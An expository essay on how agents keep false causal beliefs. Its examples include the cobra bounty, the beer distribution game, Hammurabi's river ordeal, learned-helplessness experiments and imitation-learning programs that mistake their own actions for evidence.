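The agent also needs to see something its model rules out completely. Suppose the governor is certain of a model in which snakes multiply by chance in one year out of a thousand. Ten such years in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but Bayes' rule would still leave him certain of the model, because he has no other to compare it with. A real governor would surely lose confidence in it long before then, so the framework's sharp distinction between impossible and improbable events is one of its less realistic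 features.

### A story that probably never happened

The governor in this story is best read as an invented character, like the tribe that prays for the sunrise. The Indian conservation group Friends of Snakes concludes from the historical evidence that the cobra breeding "almost certainly never happened". *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* also finds little evidence for the story, which became popular after the German economist Horst Siebert used it in a 2001 book.

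But people do respond to bounties this way. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid one cent for each rat tail. Some rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed.

In the usual version of the cobra story, the worst comes after the bounty ends, when the breeders release their worthless snakes. The equations above cannot represent this because Halpern and colleagues assume that the true model stays the same in every period and that chance factors are redrawn each time, so only what the agent has learned carries over. When the governor cancels the bounty, the number of snakes immediately returns to 1, and he has lost 3 points of utility for one year. The equations also cannot represent the early months in which the bounty seemed to work.

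The mistake would do far more harm if the extra snakes stayed. Suppose the number remains at 2 forever, so that he gets −4 a year instead of −2 after cancelling the bounty. If he values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the later losses add up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18, and the mistake loses him 21 points in total instead of 3. In a model without carry-over, trial and error seems to risk little, because the agent can always undo a bad action by stopping.

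One could extend the model by giving each variable a date, as Ambuehl and colleagues describe for feedback loops. This year's breeding would then have an arrow to next year's snakes. The graph would still have no loops, but it would need a copy of every variable for every year, and the governor would have far more possible arrows to consider.

### Rebuilding the model plank by plank

A person who has to give up a causal model must find another among many possible ones. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, four allow 543, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, argue that people cannot be considering all of these. The title refers to the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace only one plank at a time because they need the rest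 of the ship to stay afloat.

On this account, a learner holds a single causal model and makes small changes to it, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow, when new evidence does not fit. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or none. The learner therefore has at most 12 such changes to consider, compared with 542 other graphs. In the framework of Halpern and colleagues, this corresponds to an agent that is certain of one model at a time and switches to another when the evidence no longer fits.

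*Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports two experiments in which people intervened repeatedly on systems of three or four variables to work out what caused what. They mostly succeeded. Their successive judgments depended on one another, as we would expect if each person was revising an old model instead of starting again. They did badly when there was a lot of background noise. Somebody who keeps only one model, and no record of how strongly the evidence supports the alternatives, could easily revise it because of a chance event.

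People's judgments could depend on one another because they make small changes to a model, or because they keep it unchanged until it fails and then look anywhere for a new one. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) propose a rule of the second kind, called "Win-Stay, Lose-Sample". The learner keeps a hypothesis while it fits the evidence, and otherwise draws a new one at random, favouring those with more support. They show that this simple procedure can approximate Bayesian inference. It differs from making small changes mainly in how far the next model is likely to be from the last.

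Small changes can correct some wrong graphs. The man with the supplement only needs to reverse the arrow from marker to health. The woman could correct hers by adding arrows from Home to Tea and Recovery, then removing the one from Tea to Recovery, but only if she thinks of Home as a variable.

The governor has not thought of breeding, so he can only revise his model using the bounty, the hunting and the snakes. He could keep his graph, Bounty → Hunting → Snakes, and change the last equation to Snakes := 1 + Hunting. This fits everything he has seen, but he would then believe that killing snakes produces more of them. Or he could add an arrow from the bounty to the snakes, with the equation Snakes := 1 − Hunting + 2 × Bounty. This fits equally well and is correct about the effects of both the bounty and the hunting.

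Either repair would lead him to cancel the bounty. He cannot tell from his data which repair is right, because people have hunted only when he paid them to. He could find out by sending soldiers to hunt snakes without a bounty. Even with the better repair, he would not know how the bounty produces snakes, so he would not think to keep the bounty and search for breeding pens.

### Allowing for what one has not thought of

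An agent may know that its model is probably incomplete without knowing what is missing. The basic framework has no room for this. However many times the agent has had to abandon a model, it is always certain that the truth is among the models it currently considers. Halpern and colleagues therefore add two quantities. The first, ξ(a), is the agent's estimate of the chance that action *a* will produce something it cannot explain. The other, v*, is the value it puts on such a surprise, including everything that follows. The value of an action becomes

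V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected utility now + δ × value of continuing),

where δ is the weight on the next period. A further rule adjusts ξ after each observation.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that the governor sees no chance of a surprise if he leaves things as they are. Doing without a bounty for ever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. If he thinks that a bounty has the same chance ξ of surprising him every year until it does, he will do without it when

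v* < −19 − 1/ξ.

With a 10 per cent chance of surprise each year, he will hold back only if he values a surprise at less than −29.

Someone who knew about the breeding could work out the right value for the surprise. The governor would get −5 in the year of the surprise, then cancel the bounty and get −2 a year, for a discounted total of −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23. With this value, he should hold back if ξ is more than 25 per cent. If the extra snakes never went away, the value would be −5 + 0.9 × (−40) = −41, and he should hold back if ξ is more than about 4.5 per cent.

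The governor can't do either calculation, because both depend on something he has not thought of. He might estimate ξ from how often earlier decrees had baffling results. If 3 out of 20 did, he could set it at 15 per cent. But he would have to decide which decrees were similar enough to count, and the results of a salt tax may be a poor guide to those of a bounty on snakes. An estimate of v* is even harder to defend, because the worst surprises may be of a kind that has never happened before. The formula also uses the same v* for every action, so a surprise from a bounty on snakes counts the same as one from releasing mongooses across the city.

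Halpern and colleagues describe v* as the agent's best guess and discuss surprise mainly as something that might attract an agent. In their account, an action with poor known results but a good chance of revealing something new appeals only when the agent has no better option. The same formula can describe caution if v* is low enough. An agent could therefore use it to justify either a bold experiment or doing nothing, depending on two numbers for which it has little evidence.

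Delays make ξ even harder to estimate. If the governor lowers his estimate of ξ after each quiet month, he will be most confident just before the first bred snakes escape.

### The beer game

In an experiment by the management scientist John Sterman, people missed effects of their own actions even though they had written those actions down. The experiment, reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published as a journal article in 1989), used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach management students.

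Four players form a team that supplies beer. The retailer sells to customers and orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Every week, players use their stock to fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order themselves. An order takes time to reach the supplier and the beer takes time to travel back, so even a prompt delivery arrives three or four weeks after the order. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. Players may not talk to each other about the game, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

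Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ends after about 36 weeks. Sterman analysed 11 games with reliable records, played by 44 students and business executives. The teams spent $2,028 on average. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204.

Nearly every player's stock ran out, then piled up. The swings grew along the chain, and the factory's orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight. To find out why, Sterman fitted this rule to each player's orders:

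Order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order), or nothing if this is negative.

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the average player's was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players' values exceeded two-thirds. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders.

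Suppose a player is 20 cases short, tries to correct 65 per cent of any shortfall each week and waits three weeks for deliveries. If she forgets what she has already ordered, she will order 13 extra cases in each of the three weeks, or 39 in all. If she remembers, she will order 13, then about 5, then about 2, roughly the 20 she needs. Sterman compares forgetful players to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past.

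The factory manager on a team called Grizzly had exactly the forgetful player's settings. The distributor never ordered more than 20 cases a week from this factory, but the manager's orders reached 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. On a team called Suds, the factory manager took full account of the beer on order, and the factory's orders varied less than the distributor's.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising from four cases to a peak of between 12 and 40, then falling to between 0 and 12. They blamed customers for ordering more and then cutting their orders just as the beer arrived. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble, and some refused to believe the real figures.

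The sketches are weaker evidence than the orders, because a factory manager does receive orders that rise and fall and cannot know that customers did not start the changes. Teammates also caused much of the variation that any one player faced. Players seem to have overlooked their own share of it. A very large order can empty the supplier's shelves, which makes the player wait longer, run shorter of beer and order even more.

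An earlier experiment by Sterman avoided the problem of teammates by having each participant manage investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. Participants still produced large cycles, underestimated the delay between action and result, and failed to allow for investments they had already started.

Sterman doubts that individual managers outside the laboratory forget what they have on order, but he thinks the same error can arise when many firms respond to one shortage without knowing each other's plans. Each property developer, for example, knows about its own half-built offices but may not know how many its competitors are building. The full supply line is then missing from every developer's model.

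A player who forgot the beer already on its way would order too much after running short, even knowing in advance that customers would order eight cases a week. Many players thought they would have done better with a better forecast of customer demand, but orders still swung when researchers later ran the game with constant demand that they announced to every player before the start.

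## False beliefs that the agent's own behaviour preserves

Players in the beer game misjudged the effects of their own orders, but they could at least tell from the unwanted beer that something had gone wrong. Some false beliefs never produce such evidence, because they lead the agent to actions whose visible results agree with them. For example, a woman who drinks tea with every cold because she believes it speeds her recovery will never learn how quickly she recovers without it.

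### The ritual before dawn

The tribe that prays before every sunrise is the simplest case. Halpern and colleagues describe it with two binary variables besides utility, here called Prayer and Sunrise. The tribe believes that the sun rises if and only if they pray (Sunrise := Prayer), but it rises whether or not they pray (Sunrise := 1).

| | What the tribe's model predicts | What the true model predicts |
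|---|---|---|
| Pray | The sun rises | The sun rises |
| Do not pray | The sun stays down | The sun rises |

Both models predict that the sun will rise after the tribe prays, so a morning with prayer gives no reason to prefer either. Only a morning without prayer would distinguish them, but the tribe always prays because it expects a utility of 9 from a day with prayer and 0 from a day without. These figures would fit a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that reduces utility by 1, in which case the tribe could get 10 a day by not praying.

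Halpern and colleagues call this situation a steady state. Formally, a steady state is a pair (μ, a), where μ stands for the agent's beliefs, including those it would fall back on after a surprise, and *a* is an action. The pair must meet two conditions:

1. No available action has a higher value than *a*, given μ.
2. Whatever values the external factors take, the result of *a* in the true model leaves the agent's current beliefs unchanged.

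The value of an action includes what the agent expects to learn from it:

V(a, μ) = Σ μ(M) × π(u) × [U(a, M, u) + δ × max V(a′, μ′)], summed over the models M and the settings *u* of the external factors.

Here μ(M) is the probability the agent assigns to model M, π(u) is the probability of the setting *u*, and U is the utility in the current period. The last term is the value of the best action in the next period, after the agent has updated its beliefs to μ′. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience.

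The tribe meets both conditions. According to its model, praying every day is worth 9/(1 − δ), and missing one morning would lower this by 9. The sun rises after each prayer, as the tribe expects, so its beliefs don't change. The definition of a steady state doesn't require beliefs to be true, although the governor who cancelled his bounty on cobras also ends in one with a correct model.

If the whole tribe overslept just once and the sun rose anyway, they would have to give up their model. Halpern and colleagues assume that they would then adopt the true one.

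### Settling down, or switching for ever

Halpern and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, an agent's beliefs and actions always converge to a steady state if the true model is among those it could fall back on. In such a world, each model either predicts an observation or rules it out, so the agent's beliefs change only when it has to discard a model it considered possible. The number of models is finite and the agent never discards the true one, so its beliefs can change only a limited number of times (at most 99 for an agent with 100 models).

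The agent may still settle on a false model. The tribe, for example, satisfies every condition of the theorem, since the truth is among its fallback beliefs, and it is in a steady state from the first morning.

When chance is involved, the agent may never settle. Halpern and colleagues show this with a choice between two options, which we can picture as the left and right levers on a gambling machine. The player considers only two models, both of them wrong.

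| | Right lever wins | Left lever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose she leans towards model R and pulls the right lever. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of model R by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75. If she starts out ten to one in favour of model R, ten wins and ten losses bring the odds down to about 0.56 to one. She now thinks the left lever is better and switches. The left lever also wins half the time, as model R predicts, so the odds gradually shift back towards model R and she returns to the right lever. She never stops switching, because whichever lever she pulls has the record she expects of the worse one.

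No single result can refute either model, since both allow wins and losses on both levers, but her whole record is very unlikely under both. Over 1,000 rounds, half on each lever, the expected number of wins under either model is about 625, whereas she will have about 500, more than eight standard deviations too few. However, Bayes' rule only compares the models she considers, and these two fit her record equally badly. If she had given the true model even a small probability at the start, she would eventually have come to believe it.

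Switching does no harm here because the levers are equally good, but it would if changing levers carried a penalty. In the long run she pulls each lever about half the time. Her overall pattern of choice can therefore be stable, as it is in the dieter's personal equilibrium, even though no single action is.

### When one test is worth its cost

The tribe could test the belief by skipping the ritual once. Whether a member thinks this is worthwhile depends on how much she doubts the belief, what she would lose if it were true, and how long she could benefit from finding out that it was false.

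Let *x* be the probability she gives to the belief being false. If it is true, a missed morning costs her C. If it is false, she gains G on that day and on every later day, which is worth G/(1 − δ) in total. The test is worth its cost if

x × G/(1 − δ) > (1 − x) × C.

For the tribe, C is 9 and G is 1. If δ is 0.9, she should skip a prayer only if she thinks the belief is at least 47 per cent likely to be false. The threshold falls to a little over 8 per cent if δ is 0.99, and to 0.9 per cent if δ is 0.999. Patient agents have more to gain from knowledge, so they should test even beliefs that they hold quite firmly.

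But if *x* is zero, the left side is zero no matter how patient she is. The tribe never experiments because an agent that is certain of its model expects every test to turn out as the model predicts, so it would give up nothing to see the result.

The calculation also assumes that the god forgives. If people think that one missed prayer would keep the sun down for ever, the test puts every future day at risk, and C becomes 9/(1 − δ). The factor 1/(1 − δ) then cancels, and the test is worthwhile only if *x* is above 90 per cent, however patient the agent is, because patience adds equal weight to the permanent loss and the permanent gain.

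A single test is also rarely decisive when chance plays a part. Suppose the woman with a cold thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that tea does nothing. Without tea, she would recover quickly from 80 per cent of her colds at home if tea does nothing, but from only 40 per cent if it helps. One quick recovery without tea doubles the odds that it does nothing, which raises her probability from 10 to 18 per cent. She would need several such colds before she gave up tea, and each might last longer without it.

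An agent can also explore too much. Halpern and colleagues point out that when outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent may keep choosing an action with a poor immediate payoff because it thinks the result might be informative, even though it never is.

### Lightning and the river

In these examples the agent faces nature. When the evidence comes from other people, it depends on their habits too. Economists study such cases with the concept of self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined as a situation in which each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. They may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, since nobody does. The better-known Nash equilibrium also requires each player to be right about what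 would follow if she alone acted differently. (The 1993 paper stated conditions under which the two lead to the same outcome, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and repaired the theorem with a stronger condition.)

The book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* connects these false beliefs with the difference between passive and active learning. People passively learn the consequences of what they do, but they can learn the consequences of other actions only by trying them, and they often have little incentive to try.

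Patient people have an incentive to test their beliefs, but Fudenberg and Levine (2006) argue in *Superstition and Rational Learning* that they will expose some false beliefs and leave others alone. Their example is the second law in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which required an accused man to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused man took the accuser's house.

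The law seems to rest on the superstition that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the law uses a river, accusers and judges at all. If people would believe this superstition, the authorities could have taught them instead that lightning strikes criminals, which would deter crime just as well without any of these.

In their answer, children grow up thinking the official story is very likely true, but not certain. As patient young adults, they then experiment. If the story is that lightning strikes criminals, a young man commits a few crimes and finds that it strikes him no more often than before. Most of his friends find the same, and the story no longer deters them.

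The river story involves two decisions. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and if he does, an accuser decides whether to name him or falsely accuse somebody else. Suppose that anyone who jumps into the river drowns half the time, guilty or not. Suppose also that death costs 10, that the crime is worth 2 to the criminal, and that a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser. These are the accuser's average payoffs:

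| | Accuse the guilty man | Accuse an innocent man |
|---|---|---|
| If the river spares the innocent | −5 | −8 |
| In fact | −5 | −3 |

An accuser who believes in the river tells the truth. A young man who tries a crime therefore faces an even chance of drowning, for an average payoff of 2 − 5 = −3, and learns correctly that crime leaves him worse off on average. Crime becomes rare, so most people seldom can accuse anyone.

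This removes the incentive to test the river. An accuser who lies loses 3 if the superstition is true and gains 2 each time if it is false. Suppose one lie would settle whether it is true. If she were called as a witness every year and valued each year's payoff at 95 per cent of the previous year's, she should try a lie if she thought there was more than a 7 per cent chance that the superstition was false. If she were called once every 50 years, the next occasion would count for only about 8 per cent as much as the present one, and the chance would have to be more than 58 per cent. Above 60 per cent, she would lie even if she had nothing to learn.

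Whether a false belief can survive depends on how far someone must depart from ordinary behaviour to test it. Anyone can test the lightning story by departing from her usual conduct. To test the river story, she has to wait until somebody else commits a crime, and then depart from her usual conduct. Fudenberg and Levine prove, for a certain class of games, that beliefs like the river story can survive among patient people, while the lightning story cannot. An earlier version of the paper, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), concludes that Hammurabi's law used as much superstition as patient, rational learning allows.

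The river is also needed to keep accusers honest. If the law punished anyone a witness named, a witness would risk nothing by lying and would gain 2. She could work this out without experimenting, and criminals would have nothing to fear.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* also discusses several weaknesses of the example. People who die in the river learn nothing, so the players are better understood as families or gangs that remember. Accusers who can arrange the crime themselves, such as a husband who murders his wife and blames a stranger, can test the river whenever they like. But people distrust anyone who claims to have witnessed one serious crime after another, which keeps opportunities to test the river rare.

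The most serious difficulty is crime unrelated to experimenting, such as theft by the desperate. If there is enough of it, witnesses gain the experience to learn that the superstition about the river is false. The amount of crime required falls towards zero as people become more patient, so the superstition is most likely to survive among people who are only moderately patient or in places with very little crime.

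The river ordeal did last a long time. Töyräänvuori, in *Trial by Water through the Ages*, finds it in Near Eastern texts from the Middle Bronze Age (2200–1550 BCE), and trials by water are best known today from European witch trials some three thousand years later. Its long survival fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since religious authority could also have kept the practice alive. Either way, spectators would have learned little, because they did not know which of the people who drowned had been innocent.

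### Dogs that stopped trying

An agent can also preserve the belief that its actions have no effect by not acting. The best-known experiments on this began in the 1960s, when psychologists gave dogs painful electric shocks.

In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe their 1967 experiment on three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. The experimenters "yoked" each dog in the second group to one in the first, so that it received the same shocks, but pressing its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups learned this quickly, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks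 alone could not explain the difference between them.

About two-thirds of the roughly 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks in studies between 1965 and 1969 later failed to learn to escape, compared with about 5 per cent of other dogs. The dogs that failed were physically able to jump. Some jumped the barrier between trials, and dogs that had sat through repeated shocks often bounded across the box when the experimenter opened the door at the end.

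Maier and Seligman proposed that the yoked dogs had learned something true in the hammock and then applied it in the box, where it was false. In the hammock, the probability that a shock would end was the same whatever the dog did, so the contingency was zero for every action, and the dog came to expect that nothing it did would help. In the box, jumping would have helped, but a dog that expected it to be useless did not jump. On this account, the effect of jumping is a missed consequence, which the dog does not discover because of its own passivity.

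The error might also have persisted because the animals failed to use evidence they saw. In a test with rats, the shock ended three seconds after the rat ran to the other side of the box. Rats that had never received inescapable shocks learned to cope with the delay. Rats that had received them sometimes ran across too, but showed no sign of learning that running ended the shock.

Fifty years after their first experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals that have control learn that they have it.

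The evidence comes mostly from rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel, and from yoked rats whose wheel did nothing. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes rats fearful and slow to escape later. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. When researchers switched off this part of the cortex in rats with working wheels, the rats turned their wheels as well as ever but later behaved as if they had had no control. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the same area in yoked rats, and these rats later escaped well. Protection therefore depended on what the rat's brain registered, not on whether its wheel worked.

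Female rats learned to turn the wheel as efficiently as males but gained no protection from doing so. They seem to have learned it as a habit, through brain circuits that are insensitive to whether an action affects the outcome. An animal can therefore use an effective action skilfully without perceiving a link between the action and its effect.

The timing also counts against the original theory. In 1967 Overmier and Seligman found that dogs seemed normal 48 hours after inescapable shocks. If a dog is passive because it believes that nothing works, and it keeps that belief because it never tries, two days in a kennel should make no difference, since nothing there teaches it that jumping works. Baratta and colleagues attribute the recovery to the serotonin cells, which return to their usual sensitivity within a few days. The effects of control last much longer. Young rats that had been able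 to end shocks at 35 days old were still protected when they received inescapable shocks 56 days later.

Not everyone accepts the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary from 2021, argues that there is not yet enough evidence to deny that animals can learn helplessness. A review by Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still traces helplessness to repeatedly perceiving a lack of control. A dog that sits still gets no evidence that jumping works, whatever keeps it still. But it is now doubtful that a false belief kept the dogs still, and people who cite them as proof that such beliefs sustain themselves are relying on the older theory.

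### The manager who blamed his team

The tribe never tries the alternative, but an agent can also try many different actions and draw the wrong lesson from each. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who overestimates his own ability while trying to learn about an outside factor that affects which action is best. One example is a manager who has to decide how closely to control his team without knowing how productive it is.

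Numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that each year

Output = Skill + Team − ½ × |Freedom − Team|.

Skill is the manager's ability, Team is his team's ability, and Freedom is how much he leaves to the team's judgement. The vertical bars stand for the size of the gap between Team and Freedom, so the manager does best when he sets Freedom equal to Team. His skill is 30, but he is certain that it is 39. The team's ability is 50, and his initial estimate of it is correct. Every year he uses the latest output to revise that estimate.

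| Year | Freedom | Output he expects | Actual output | New estimate of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 89 | 80 | 44 |
| 2 | 44 | 83 | 77 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 79 | 75 | 37.3 |
| In the long run | 32 | 71 | 71 | 32 |

In the first year, output falls 9 short of what he expects. He is sure of his own skill, so he concludes that the team must be worse than he thought. A team ability of 44 would explain the result exactly, since 39 + 44 − ½ × 6 = 80. He therefore gives the team less freedom. This mistake lowers output to 77, which disappoints him again and makes him think even less of the team.

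The process stops when his estimate of the team has fallen to 32. He then expects an output of 71 and gets 71, so he no longer sees anything that contradicts his beliefs. He began with a correct view of the team and an output of 80, so learning has reduced his annual output by 9 points.

The damage comes from acting on what he learns. If head office had fixed the team's freedom at 50, he would still have underestimated the team, but only by 6, and output would have stayed at 80. A Bayesian manager, who weighed all his past results, would change his mind more slowly but in the same direction. Heidhues and colleagues prove that learning is self-defeating in this way in a broad class of situations, even when the agent's initial belief about the outside factor is correct.

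An equally underconfident manager does less harm in this example. If he thinks that his skill is 21, the first year's output of 80 is higher than he expected, so he raises his estimate of the team to 68. He then gives the team too much freedom, and output falls to 71 when he expected 89. This time the disappointment moves his estimate back towards the truth. His estimate settles at 56 and output at 77, a loss of only 3 points.

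In this model the manager can never learn about his own ability. Lemoine (2018) studies agents who can learn about theirs, and who try harder when they are more confident. If they think effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence, because confident agents put in more effort and so get more evidence about themselves. As a result, they end up underconfident on average. If they think instead that effort exposes them more to luck, they end up overconfident on average.

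Experimental support for the theory of misguided learning is incomplete. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tests the theory's predictions in the laboratory and notes that the theory could explain why more feedback does not always help people correct their actions. In a different experiment, an unreliable marker graded participants' tests. Overconfident participants thought the marker less accurate than other participants did, as the theory predicts, but the researchers found no evidence that the way participants learned caused this difference.

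The manager could discover his mistake by giving the team its old freedom back for a year. Given his final beliefs, he would expect output of 39 + 32 − ½ × 18 = 62, but it would be 80, as it was in the first year. If results vary from year to year, he may remember the first year as lucky. Because he is certain of his skill, he thinks the test would lose him 9 points and teach him nothing, when it would gain him 9 points a year. If he gave each year 95 per cent of the weight of the one before, he would find the test worthwhile once he saw a 5 per cent chance that his skill was 30 and the team's ability 50.

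## Mistaking one's own action for evidence about the world

Agents learn by watching others as well as from their own results, which exposes them to a different mistake. For example, a novice follows an expert mushroom picker through the woods. Everything she puts in her basket turns out to be edible, so he correctly learns that mushrooms in the basket are safe. The next day he goes alone, picks mushrooms at random, and concludes that they are safe because they are in his basket. The expert's choices were evidence about the mushrooms because she knew which ones were poisonous, but the novice doesn't know, so his picking a mushroom is no evidence that it is safe.

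### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this mistake in computer programs that learn to act by predicting what experts do. Its simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program is trained on a long record of her choices and their results, but the record does not include what she knew. Because she always chooses correctly, every entry is either "box 1, prize" or "box 2, prize".

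Let Location be the box that holds the prize, Choice the box that somebody opens, and Contents what is inside the opened box. The causal graph has three arrows:

Location → Choice, Location → Contents, Choice → Contents.

Location is a common cause of Choice and Contents, and the program never sees it. This does no harm while the program only predicts. When the expert opens box 1, the program infers that the prize is in box 1, and it is always right:

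P(prize | Choice = 1) = 1 × P(Location = 1 | Choice = 1) + 0 × P(Location = 2 | Choice = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Now suppose the program has to open a box itself and imitates the expert. It has seen her open each box half the time, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with hers, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

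The program should have treated its choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from Location to Choice. Its choice then reveals nothing about where the prize is, and the adjustment formula gives

P(prize | do(Choice = 1)) = 1 × P(Location = 1) + 0 × P(Location = 2) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth nothing, and opening a box costs 0.7. The deluded program will expect a profit and open a box, paying 0.7 for a chance worth 0.5.

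The program needs the causal graph for the second calculation because a different graph could produce the same record but give a different answer. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the arrow ran from Choice to Location, so that choosing a box put the prize there, then P(prize | do(Choice = 1)) would be 1.

### When losing raises confidence

With only one box to open, the program soon finds out whether it was right. Over a longer series of choices, the delusion can get worse. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses among five gambling machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A program that knows all these figures, but not which machine is best, imitates the expert for 20 rounds.

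Suppose the program tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular rival, is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But if the program treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss then doubles the odds (6 × ⅓ = 2), and a win multiplies them by 18. Each play of machine 3 therefore makes the program more confident that it is the best, even if every play is a loss.

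Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each method. In one run with the wrong method, the program chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In another it settled on a different bad machine, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When the program treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mainly choosing the best one. Six runs are too few to test the methods, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

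The same mistake can affect language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote. People often know things they do not spell out, so a confident statement in human writing is some evidence that it is true. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. If the model treats that text as the work of someone who knew who wrote the paper, it will become more confident that Maxwell did, and build on the guess.

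How much this matters depends on what other information the model has. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, that page gives the author's name, and the model's own words add no further evidence about who the author is. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be serious mainly when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot get more information.

### Teaching with an expert who answers

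A program with the full causal graph could do the right calculation directly. Programs that learn from examples usually have no such graph, so Ortega and colleagues propose getting the same result by training them with two error signals, one for observations and one for actions.

The program predicts each observation before receiving it. The lower the probability it assigned to the actual observation, the larger the penalty it receives. This is ordinary training, also called factual teaching.

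For actions, the program predicts what the expert would do and then takes an action of its own. Only afterwards does the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveal what she would have done in the same position. The penalty is

−log P(the expert's action),

where P is the probability that the program had given to that action. The program's own action then becomes part of the history, and the expert's answer plays no further role. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the program pays for failing to predict an action that nobody took.

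To see why it works, suppose that the program must choose a box twice and can't look inside after the first choice. It picks box 1. The expert then says which box she would choose next, and half the time she says box 2, because the program's choice had no connection with the prize. After many games, the program learns that its first choice doesn't predict the expert's answer. If the program can look and finds a frog in box 1, the expert always says box 2, so the program learns to switch. It learns to use the results of its actions as evidence and to ignore the fact that it chose those actions.

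The method needs an expert who can respond to the program's mistakes, so a record of her past choices is not enough. If she opened box 1 in the recorded game and the program opens box 2, the record doesn't include what happens next. The program can't switch to another game in which she opened box 2, because the prize was in box 2 in that game. Recording more games would not help, since she never opens the box with the frog. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning to act from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem, and solving it would require some assumptions about what the expert might have known.

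### One's own trials and other people's records

Most reinforcement learning programs learn by acting and seldom use causal graphs. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that these programs usually do not need them. When an agent learns from its own trials, it has access to everything that influenced its choices, so no hidden variable can influence both its actions and its rewards.

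They explain this with an example from hockey. A player close to the goal is equally likely to be healthy or injured, and so is the goalkeeper. The player shoots if and only if he is healthy. A shot scores if and only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured.

| Player close to the goal | How often this happens | Does he shoot? | Chance that a shot would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | ½ | Always | ½ |
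| Injured | ½ | Never | 0 |

A coach has match records that include players' positions but not their injuries. At close range, healthy players always shoot and score half the time, while injured players, who make up half of those in that position, never shoot and would miss if they did. Half of the recorded shots from close range therefore score, but if the coach ordered every player in that position to shoot, only ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼ of the shots would. A player knows whether he is healthy, so he can learn that he scores with half of his shots when healthy, and he would score at the same rate if ordered to shoot on such a day.

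The general result applies to any action A and outcome Y. If X includes all the direct causes of A, and nothing that A affects, then

P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A).

Intervening on A removes the arrows into it, but once we know the values of all the variables those arrows come from, we learn nothing more about them by observing A.

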